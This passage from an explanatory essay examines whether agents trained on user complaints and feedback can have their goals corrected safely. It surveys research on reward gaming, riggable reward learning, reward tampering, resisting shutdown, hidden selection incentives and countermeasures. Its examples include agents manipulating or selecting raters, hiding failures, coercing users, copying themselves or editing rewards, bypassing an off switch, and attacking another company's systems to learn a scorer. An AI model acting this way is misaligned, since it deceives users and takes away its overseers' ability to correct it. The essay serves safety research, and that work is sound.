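or k > 1/30. Each beat has to count for more than about 3.3 percentage points of complaint-free weeks. This fixes the example, but only because the company has decided how much health is worth. If complaints could adjust k as well, they would push it down, since a lower k leads to an agent that draws fewer complaints.

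The loop would also choose correctly if complaints about not getting fitter pushed B's complaint rate above 30%. Dissatisfaction therefore corrects the goal only when the failure annoys people more than the remedy does. This is clearly the case for a broken recipe app, but it may not be for an agent meant to get people to exercise.

### What complaints leave out

Users can't complain about harm they haven't noticed. Users who got reward B don't know that their heart rate would have dropped by six beats under reward A. People who adopted a false belief while talking to Claude mostly kept giving good ratings. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) treats user satisfaction as a hidden quantity that developers can infer only from sparse, noisy behaviour over days or weeks. Its designers therefore check new rewards against other measures and then in live use. A test lasting several weeks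 would still miss a harm that takes years to appear.

A health agent can also reduce complaints by lowering users' expectations. If it persuades them that 72 beats per minute is the best they can hope for at their age, they may be sincerely content. The outer loop would count this preference shifting as an improvement.

A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* treats it as weak evidence of success when a user continues without correcting the agent. That is reasonable for a single reply, but people also stop complaining when they find that complaining makes no difference.

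The unhappiest users may leave. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 users complain every week and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 stop using the agent, only 5 of the remaining 85 users complain, and the complaint rate drops from 20% to about 6% although nobody is any happier. A bad answer may also continue to harm users after they leave. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant whose user becomes dissatisfied and disengages, after which nothing further happens to the assistant.

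Developers can measure some of this. The method in *TRACE* (2026) searches agents' conversations for signs of dissatisfaction. It gives an abruptly abandoned session the same weight as a thumbs-down, and treats a sudden change of topic as a possible sign that the user gave up. Counting the 15 departures as complaints would bring the rate in the example back to 20%. However, people also leave because they got what they wanted, so penalising a health agent for every departure would give it an incentive to keep its users dependent on it.

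### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, thinks the plan would fail much more dangerously with very capable agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he gives examples of how an agent could game measured signals. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. If it depends on Spanish exam results, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding users' satisfaction to the reward only provides another signal to game, because the agent could force people to give good feedback or alter them so that they show less distress.

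Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that their two-level design is more sophisticated than this. He finds their description vague, but takes it to mean a small learning system inside the reward function. The user presses a button marked "good" or "bad", and the small system uses these presses to set the weights on, say, 100 measurements, from body mass index to company profits. He argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every combination would make a powerful agent dangerous. He doubts that the single objective in Silver and Sutton's footnote is exactly equivalent to the two-level design, but says that this objective would also fail, because the agent could manipulate the feedback.

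This argument depends heavily on the word "every". Reward A in the health example was a good choice, partly because the agent could only send messages. The premise is more plausible for the agents Byrnes has in mind, which can coerce people, steal money and copy themselves, because an agent has no reason to protect anything its reward leaves out. But he supports the premise with examples and an offer to explain how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down. Asking for a written reward function is fair when a proposal has no formula or algorithm, but it doesn't prove that every possible reward is bad. Byrnes thinks that a good one probably exists and that nobody has found it yet.

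Byrnes also argues that correcting a reward by trial and error would stop working once an agent could anticipate the correction. Developers already do this when they train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off and change the reward if it misbehaves. He agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. But an agent that expected developers to change its goal could plan around them, for instance by hiding whatever would alarm them, and then no sign of dissatisfaction would reach the outer loop.

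Correction can also come too late. The agents that Byrnes discusses choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations even if the reward itself is fine. The reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, and by then the agent may have copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

Byrnes limits these claims to future agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning. He thinks people can mostly take the good behaviour of current language models at face value, because it comes from imitating human text. In the comments on his post, he expected ordinary debugging to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model. A commenter predicted that such fixes would work in every case developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

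In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that reward gaming will return as a serious problem because programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. This argument applies less directly to Silver and Sutton's design, in which a neural network could interpret a user's written request. But Byrnes had already argued in the original post that learning the reward only changes the form gaming takes, because a learned reward needs its own training data and objective.

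### Does using less feedback reduce the risk?

A defender of the design could say that the outer loop uses too little human data to find clever ways of pleasing people. Suppose 1% of possible reward settings lead to gaming, and that these always produce the most satisfied users. A company that tries 10 random settings and keeps the best has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of ending up with one that leads to gaming. With 100 settings the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. Direct training on millions of ratings can search much harder than a loop that compares 10 settings.

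How much protection this gives depends on whether users' reports are pooled. A single user who spent 26 weeks with each health agent would complain about eight times under reward A and three times under reward B, a difference that might be due to chance. If the company pools reports from 1,000 users for each reward, one week is enough to show the difference clearly. Scarce feedback also makes correction harder, because a feedback loop too weak to find a rare reward that leads to gaming will usually miss a rare good reward too.

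A small error in φ can also become a large error in behaviour, because the policy trains on r_φ for a long time without anyone checking. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the reward function also gives M/20 at every time step the agent stays in a state that is only a means to the goal, waiting there earns more on average, and the agent never moves on. Step count and heart rate are also means to something the user wants.

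Measured results can limit how far the agent drifts, provided that the outer loop can't remove them. Suppose nagging scores 1 for health and 0.4 for the user's mood, while reassurance scores 0 for health and 1 for mood. With a weight w on health, nagging earns the higher reward if

w + 0.4(1 − w) > 1 − w

which requires w > 0.375. A fixed minimum weight of, say, 0.4 would therefore keep the agent from switching to reassurance, whatever users reported. Silver and Sutton don't propose such a minimum, and it would protect only what the company measures. An agent that improved heart rates by making people anxious about their health would still do well.

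### Goals that people have repaired

Silver and Sutton's comparison with human goal-setting has some support, since developers do change rewards when they see an agent gaming them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that practised customer-service tasks, some of which required follow-up questions, and then began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. The developers added two automated graders that penalised common ways of gaming the reward, and weighted each penalty according to its accuracy against human labels. The agent then asked fewer questions. The training system in *EAU* (2026) can itself revise hand-designed rewards that lead to undesirable behaviour.

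The best experimental evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They began with flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. In one, an agent gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, but its reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. Their method has three steps, which it repeats:

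1. It trains an agent on the current reward.
2. It asks a rater to compare that agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations.
3. It learns a correction and adds it to the original reward, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the rater disliked.

The repaired agents outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and generally needed far fewer comparisons than learning a good reward from scratch. So a modest amount of feedback can repair a badly chosen goal, at least when the raters are well informed.

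These simulated raters were unusually well informed, since they compared whole runs according to the true goal, with some random error. In another task, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but its flawed reward counts them all as watered whenever it visits a sprinkler. The raters objected because their comparisons took into account which tomatoes were still dry. A user who saw only what the flawed reward measured would have had no reason to object. In the insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

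In both the Beam and Cursor cases, the developers found the problem by watching the agent's behaviour. A developer who knows what to look for can do this more easily than a user who sees one conversation at a time.

### When would the correction work?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that regular correction can turn an incomplete goal into a useful one. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, but a robot's goal can include only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the robot eventually sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out.

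One of their examples is a recommender system with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. If its goal includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

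Now suppose the person can replace the goal at regular intervals. Each time, they include the features that currently matter most to them relative to the resources these use up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantees improvement until the most important features matter equally. The guarantee doesn't say how large the improvement will be, and it has several conditions:

- The person sees how all the features have changed.
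- The robot takes resources from one feature only to improve another that its goal includes.
- The world changes slowly compared with the time people need to react.
- The robot doesn't interfere with changes to its goal.

A user's complaint gives the outer loop much less information than the person in this model has. The model also assumes that the person's values don't change, so it doesn't cover an agent that makes its users easier to satisfy. Silver and Sutton see a further safety benefit in how slowly agents learn from the physical world, which may limit how fast AI improves itself. That slowness may also give people time to react in drug trials and factories, but a chatbot can give a million people bad advice before the first weekly report arrives.

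The design is therefore most promising when an agent has limited powers, users can check its results, and people can undo its mistakes. A Spanish tutor whose students take an independently run exam comes close to meeting these conditions. If it flatters them, they fail the exam, complain, and can take another course. The health agent is a harder case because its nagging bothers users long before they see the benefits of exercise.

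Byrnes's objection is strongest for agents that can act widely in the world over long periods and cause hidden or permanent harm. Such an agent could break the last of the four conditions, because it can influence the people whose reports correct its goal.

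## When would an agent steer the feedback that sets its goal?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't interfere when people correct its goal. An agent can interfere without changing any code. If it chooses when to ask for a rating, or which user to ask, it can influence the answer, which influences its goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it would benefit from this.

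### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the banker goal brings a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1. The child's incentives depend on what it expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | What choosing a parent changes | Type of learning process |
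| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Sometimes the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The goal itself | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her took away a point under either goal, banker or doctor, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The researchers call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, one can reassign the reward functions so that the best policy does.

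An invented fitness assistant shows how the same thing could happen with users. Once a month, it asks its user whether to aim for gentle exercise or hard training. Gentle exercise is easy to deliver and earns 10 points, while hard training earns 1. The user chooses gentle exercise 80% of the time if the assistant asks in the evening, when they are tired, and 30% of the time if it asks in the morning. The average reward is

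0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

for asking in the evening and 3.7 for asking in the morning. An assistant that maximises this reward asks in the evening. The user's answer is sincere, and the assistant hasn't told a lie.

### The definitions

A reward-learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after a history h, which contains everything the agent has done and observed. The expected reward of a policy π is

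V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. A policy can raise V by doing better at a likely goal, which increases R(h). It can also raise V by making an easy goal more likely, which changes P(R | h, ρ).

To detect the second effect, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions themselves:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

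A process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, the average of e(h) over future histories is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. When the parents answer independently, asking either one gives an average of half the banker reward and half the doctor reward, so the process is unriggable. When they are sure to disagree, asking the mother gives the banker reward and asking the father gives the doctor reward, so the process is riggable.

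An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the history merely provides evidence about those facts:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Suppose someone will write down the agent's goal in an hour. The agent can influence what they write, or write the goal itself. If they had instead written it an hour ago and sealed it in an envelope, the agent could only find out what the goal is.

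Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. That would include Silver and Sutton's design, in which users' complaints adjust the reward. But a riggable process only gives an agent the opportunity to steer, and training may or may not produce an agent that takes it.

### Manipulation that leaves the odds unchanged

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If it plays white, it gets a point when white wins, and if it plays black, it gets a point when black wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps these rewards but not the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent gets its point by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it presses the switch and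 loses on purpose.

A diet service could fail in the same way. If half its users wanted to lose weight and half wanted to gain it, an agent could swap the goals recorded for the two groups. The number of users recorded with each goal would stay the same, so a developer who monitored only those totals would see no change. The agent's task would become easier because many people who want to gain weight lose it without trying, and the swapped records would count that loss as success.

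Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The best behaviour is then the same for both processes.

The construction may need some strange goals. Let B be the banker reward and D the doctor reward, and suppose the parents answer independently. If both would say banker, the constructed goal is 1.5B − 0.5D. If they would disagree, it is 0.5B + 0.5D. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" considers these two cases equally likely, and their average is

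(1.5B − 0.5D + 0.5B + 0.5D) / 2 = B

The child therefore behaves as if it were learning a fixed fact about the world, but that fact is about a mixture of goals that neither parent mentioned. The theorem doesn't imply that unriggable processes are safe, since the chess agent still loses on purpose.

### Pointless questions and avoided questions

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid. Money is one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor goal, and most steps reduce the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gets the average of the two reward functions. The researchers count the mother's answer as correct, so the last column of the table shows the reward of an agent that always pursues the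 goal she would name.

| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Reward as the agent counts it | Reward under the mother's goal | Reward of an agent that follows the mother |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
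| Either answer, but always the same one | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two cases, the parents' answers never varied, so the agent had nothing to learn by asking. It still visited the mother when she would say banker, because only her actual answer gave it the full banker reward. When both parents would say doctor, it avoided asking, because an answer would have replaced its half-banker reward with the doctor reward.

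If a customer-service agent's goal depended on the survey answers it collected, it might learn to survey delighted customers whose answers it could already predict, and never survey customers whose complaints would give it a harder goal. Developers could check for this by looking at which customers receive the survey, as well as how they answer it.

### Does the reward count after the goal changes?

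The grid agents learned by trial and error, without any explicit plan to manipulate their parents. They had an advantage over many chatbots because their training credited their choice of whom to ask with the reward they later received under the resulting goal.

Standard RLHF finishes fitting the reward model before it optimises the policy, so training can't reward the policy for steering that model. Frequent retraining, as at Cursor, weakens this separation because one version's behaviour produces the feedback that trains the next. But if each round scores behaviour only with the current reward, training still doesn't directly reward the policy for making later rewards easier to earn.

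*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares agents that differ in this respect. The agents push rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

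Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

so it benefits from any change that makes later rewards easier to earn. Its best policy is to make both rocks and diamonds worth +1 and then collect both. The alternative is to judge the whole future by the reward function in force now, at time k:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

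Such an agent gains nothing from having an easier reward function later. But if it anticipates that a new reward function would change its future actions, it has a reason to prevent the change, and its best policy is to avoid the user and collect rocks. An agent that ignores future updates when choosing actions doesn't avoid the user or change the rewards, so the user corrects it along the way and it collects diamonds.

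In a product, the agent that protects its current goal might steer dissatisfied users away from the complaint form, while the one that ignores updates to its goal would have no reason to. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm can determine which kind of agent a developer gets. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally protect the current goal. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, may naturally ignore updates.

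These results are about ideal agents and depend on assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That can fail if people can see the reward function. The agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent that ignores updates and never tries to change its reward function can still benefit from feeding it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what its reward function observes, like taping pictures to a camera lens. A chatbot trained only on the current reward can likewise learn to hide a failed booking.

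Language models learn to inflate a score when they control it directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let models grade their own work. When the grades determined the reward, they rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on summaries. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but the models could remain overconfident. Steering a user is harder than writing down a high grade, so the experiment shows only that training can produce the easiest version of this behaviour. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company's systems in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how a program scored them.

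### Selection without planning

A company may train agents only on immediate reward, then choose among them by their longer-term results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that this kind of outer loop of selection can bring out behaviour that ordinary training doesn't. They call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to follow it even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the training method can reveal such an incentive even if the reward stays the same.

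In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers wanted agents that cared only about immediate reward, so defecting was the correct behaviour in this test. Cooperating is like giving up a good rating today to make a user easier to please tomorrow.

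Agents trained on immediate reward alone almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies their learning settings. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still counted only immediate reward.

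Population-based training had this effect even when it compared agents after every move, so the effect can't be explained only by earlier moves having had time to improve rewards before the outer loop compares agents. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with the better rewards in the bottom row. Q-learning made the same mistake without an outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to make it possible. Training on immediate reward therefore does not fully prevent agents from learning behaviour that benefits them later.

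Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where recommenders learned to predict clicks. Seeing an article at the top increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders by accuracy improved their predictions faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically until a single type remained.

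This happened only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%. Below that, selection was associated with less change in users than ordinary training was. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can increase an existing influence on users, but it doesn't measure how strong that influence is in a real news feed.

The researchers moved agents between copies of the environment so that an agent could not benefit from its own earlier actions. In the game, this brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, with some exceptions in small populations. It did not noticeably reduce the changes in users' interests in the news simulation.

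A company runs a similar outer loop if it trains several chatbots on ratings of single replies and keeps the one with the most returning users after a month. If one chatbot happens to make its users more dependent on it, and dependent users return more often, the company will tend to keep that chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't plan a month ahead. An agent that ignores future reward updates can be selected in the same way, because the company compares the agents' results, not what they were trained to maximise.

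Population-based training applies much stronger selection than most product tests do, because it copies whole neural networks many times within one training run.

### Treating feedback as evidence

A developer can also build an agent that assumes the user already has a goal and treats feedback as evidence about that goal, rather than letting feedback set it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this idea as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions, and a fixed parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ.

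The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it by Bayes' rule. If D is the user's feedback and a is what the agent did to get it, then

P(θ | D, a) ∝ P(D | θ, a) · P(θ)

Suppose the fitness assistant thinks its user is equally likely to want gentle exercise or hard training. It asks whether they would like gentler sessions. Users who want gentle exercise say yes 90% of the time, and the others 20% of the time, so a yes raises the probability of the gentle goal from 50% to 82%. Now suppose the assistant first remarks that the user looks exhausted, after which 95% of users say yes whatever they want. If the assistant knows this, it learns nothing from a yes, and the probability stays at 50%. It gains nothing from the leading remark and loses information that would have helped it serve the user.

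Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Under their assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. That can still be unpleasant, since an agent might interrogate a user to find out what they want. They also assume that feedback affects the world only through what the agent learns from it. If users who complain also tend to cancel a service they need, the agent has a reason to prevent complaints as well as to learn from them.

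The same reasoning can make an agent accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly allows the action only when it is good, so proposing it is worth 6 on average.

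If the human decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. With these stakes, a robot that favours acting should ask only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 95% sure of its action would bypass a human who makes one mistake in ten decisions. Bypassing the human is sometimes right, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot would bypass a competent adult for the same reason.

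An agent that shares the user's goal may also have a reason to reveal its failures. In an example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user does best by not running it, which is worth 0. With a log, the user can run it if the installation worked and skip it otherwise, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas the agent in Lang and colleagues' example hid its errors.

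An assistant that shares the user's goal may still not be open with them, though. In another example from the same paper, a user picks between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant manipulates what the user sees, making one look like a graphics machine, so that the user's choice will give it better feedback about which kind they prefer for later jobs. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if the user could tell it their preferences.

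Assistance games are difficult to solve, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), it was the first method that scaled to large problems.

### When the agent misunderstands its user

The fitness assistant gained nothing from its leading remark because it knew how the remark affected users' answers. Suppose its designers forgot to include this effect when they specified what an answer means. The assistant then treats every answer as honest evidence, raising the probability of the gentle goal to 82% after a yes and lowering it to 11% after a no.

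If the assistant has learned from experience that the remark produces a yes 95% of the time, it can predict the result:

0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.11 ≈ 0.78

The remark raises the expected probability of the gentle goal from 50% to 78%. With rewards of 10 and 1, the expected reward rises from 5.5 to about 8.0. The process is now riggable, and the assistant benefits from corrupting the feedback.

This mismatch could easily arise in practice. An agent can observe how users respond to its remarks, but it never observes θ. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that designers must specify the link between goals and feedback themselves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how a robot should update its beliefs after one human action depends on the human's entire policy. For example, a thumbs-up from someone who gives one to every reply provides almost no evidence.

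A mistaken model can also make an agent ignore correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, so the agent values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

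The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, and the average result is −1.05 even if the human gives the best possible instructions. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent treats it as further evidence about θ, since no value of θ would make the faulty agent stop. Forcing the agent to obey the command can raise the average to 0.9, unless the agent can avoid situations where the command works. Carey argues that the shutdown command matters most when the designers have made a mistake, which is when the agent's uncertainty about θ may no longer protect anyone.

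Real users may not have a fixed θ to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes not knowing which utility function a person has from not knowing whether they have one. Assistance games represent only the first kind of uncertainty. A related difficulty appears in Carroll and colleagues' examples of Alice and Bob, whose preferences change under the AI's influence. A user who hears every evening that they look exhausted may come to want gentle exercise. Their yes would then be accurate evidence of a goal the assistant had helped create.

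## Which countermeasures work, and where do they fail?

Developers who train on user feedback can change the training data, ask for ratings later, change which effects of an action earn reward, or exclude some feedback from the reward. Researchers have tested most of these methods, and several work well against one kind of feedback gaming but have no effect on another.

### Mixing in safety data

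Williams and colleagues first tried repeating their chatbots' safety training. In every training round, they added pairs of answers from HH-RLHF or PKU SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safer and less safe answers. They labelled the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad, then trained on these labels alongside the simulated users' ratings. They hoped this would keep the chatbots from trying the most harmful replies.

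Harm fell only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The safety examples probably didn't conflict much with the user-feedback examples. A chatbot can refuse a stranger's request for dangerous instructions and still approve of a dependent user's relapse, because the prompts look different.

The added data improved the chatbots' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful as before. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the countermeasure had worked.

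### Filtering out conversations that users liked

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations before training, so that a harmful one could not become a good example however highly the user had rated it. They tried four versions:

- The plain filter asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful and discarded the conversation if so.
- The constitution filter asked the same question but supplied written principles.
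- The 5-point filter scored harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2.
- Negative training used the plain question but turned harmful conversations into bad examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version did best across the four settings. The benefits of the 5-point scale and negative training were not additive when the two were combined.

In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool calls and was told that users couldn't see them and that hiding an error counts as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming bookings it hadn't made, but it learned to talk customers out of booking.

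To see why, suppose customers rate a false confirmation 9, a reply that casts doubt on the trip 6 and an honest error report 3. Without a filter, false confirmations fill the top-rated sixteenth of conversations. Once the filter removes them, the replies that cast doubt are rated highest, so training makes them more common. Honest reports are still rated lowest, so training still makes them rarer. A better judge would remove the replies that cast doubt too, but one that does so by asking about the weather in New York looks like ordinary advice. In the actual results, problematic behaviour remained common among the booking and action-advice conversations that passed the filter.

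In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised harm much better, and the conversations it let through were far less harmful than the chatbot's average conversation. The chatbot still produced harmful replies, and Williams and colleagues conclude that it can learn to do so consistently from borderline examples alone.

Suppose users rate a reply higher the more it indulges their habit, and the filter discards every reply above level 2. The best-rated replies left are just below level 2, and the worst-rated are near level 1. Training on these makes the chatbot more indulgent, and nothing in the data limits that trend to level 2. Replies at levels 3 and 4 also become more common, and because the filter discards them, training never makes them less common again. A developer could use the same judge to block harmful replies after release, but only those it detects.

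### Penalising agreement

Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's mistake:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

In the earlier example, where 55% of raters prefer agreement, a penalty of 0.2 on agreeing answers, with none on corrections, cancels their advantage. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards, however hard the developer optimised it. Shapira and colleagues show that, among policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this correction produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in answers picked as the best of several.

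The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any the model already had. It also depends on a program that can reliably detect agreement with a mistake, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Detecting this is feasible for quiz questions but much harder for moral ones, where Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most.

### Rating after the outcome is known

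Users might also give more accurate ratings if they knew what happened next. A rating at the end of a chat depends partly on the user's prediction of the outcome, and the chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, then a language model simulates the outcome. The evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation. In the backup example, the user would learn that the files were gone before rating the assistant's claim of success.

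Errors in the simulation make the ratings less accurate, but the chatbot can't exploit them by exaggerating as long as the simulating model doesn't see the chatbot's claims.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop with three products per conversation. The chatbot could see each product's features, but customers had to ask about them. The true score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customers. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

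The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally straight after the chat, so immediate ratings would have hidden a large difference in quality. But the participants only evaluated the chatbots, and a language model provided all the training feedback. The purchases weren't real, and their outcomes were easy to simulate because they depended on a table of product features. For advice about a career or a marriage, a simulator would have to guess what would happen years later. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations.

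Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The filtered booking chatbot learned this strategy. Hindsight also fails when the AI has changed what the user wants. For example, once converted, Bob would be glad he had watched the conspiracy videos.

### Ignoring reward gained by changing the user

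To remove the incentive to convert Bob, a developer can leave out any reward that depends on his conversion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. A user's preferences are an example. Let Z be the delicate state, a the agent's action and ā a default action. An ordinary agent maximises R(a, Z_a), the reward when Z changes in response to a. The path-specific objective replaces this with

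R(a, Z_ā)

which is the reward for the same action, calculated as if Z had changed only as it would have under the default.

In their toy example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Taking the short path is worth 10 points and the long way round is worth 1, and the agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into a river. The path-specific reward is calculated as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. Bob's case would work similarly if the default were to show him nothing. The objective would then resemble natural shifts reward, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, and would share its weaknesses.

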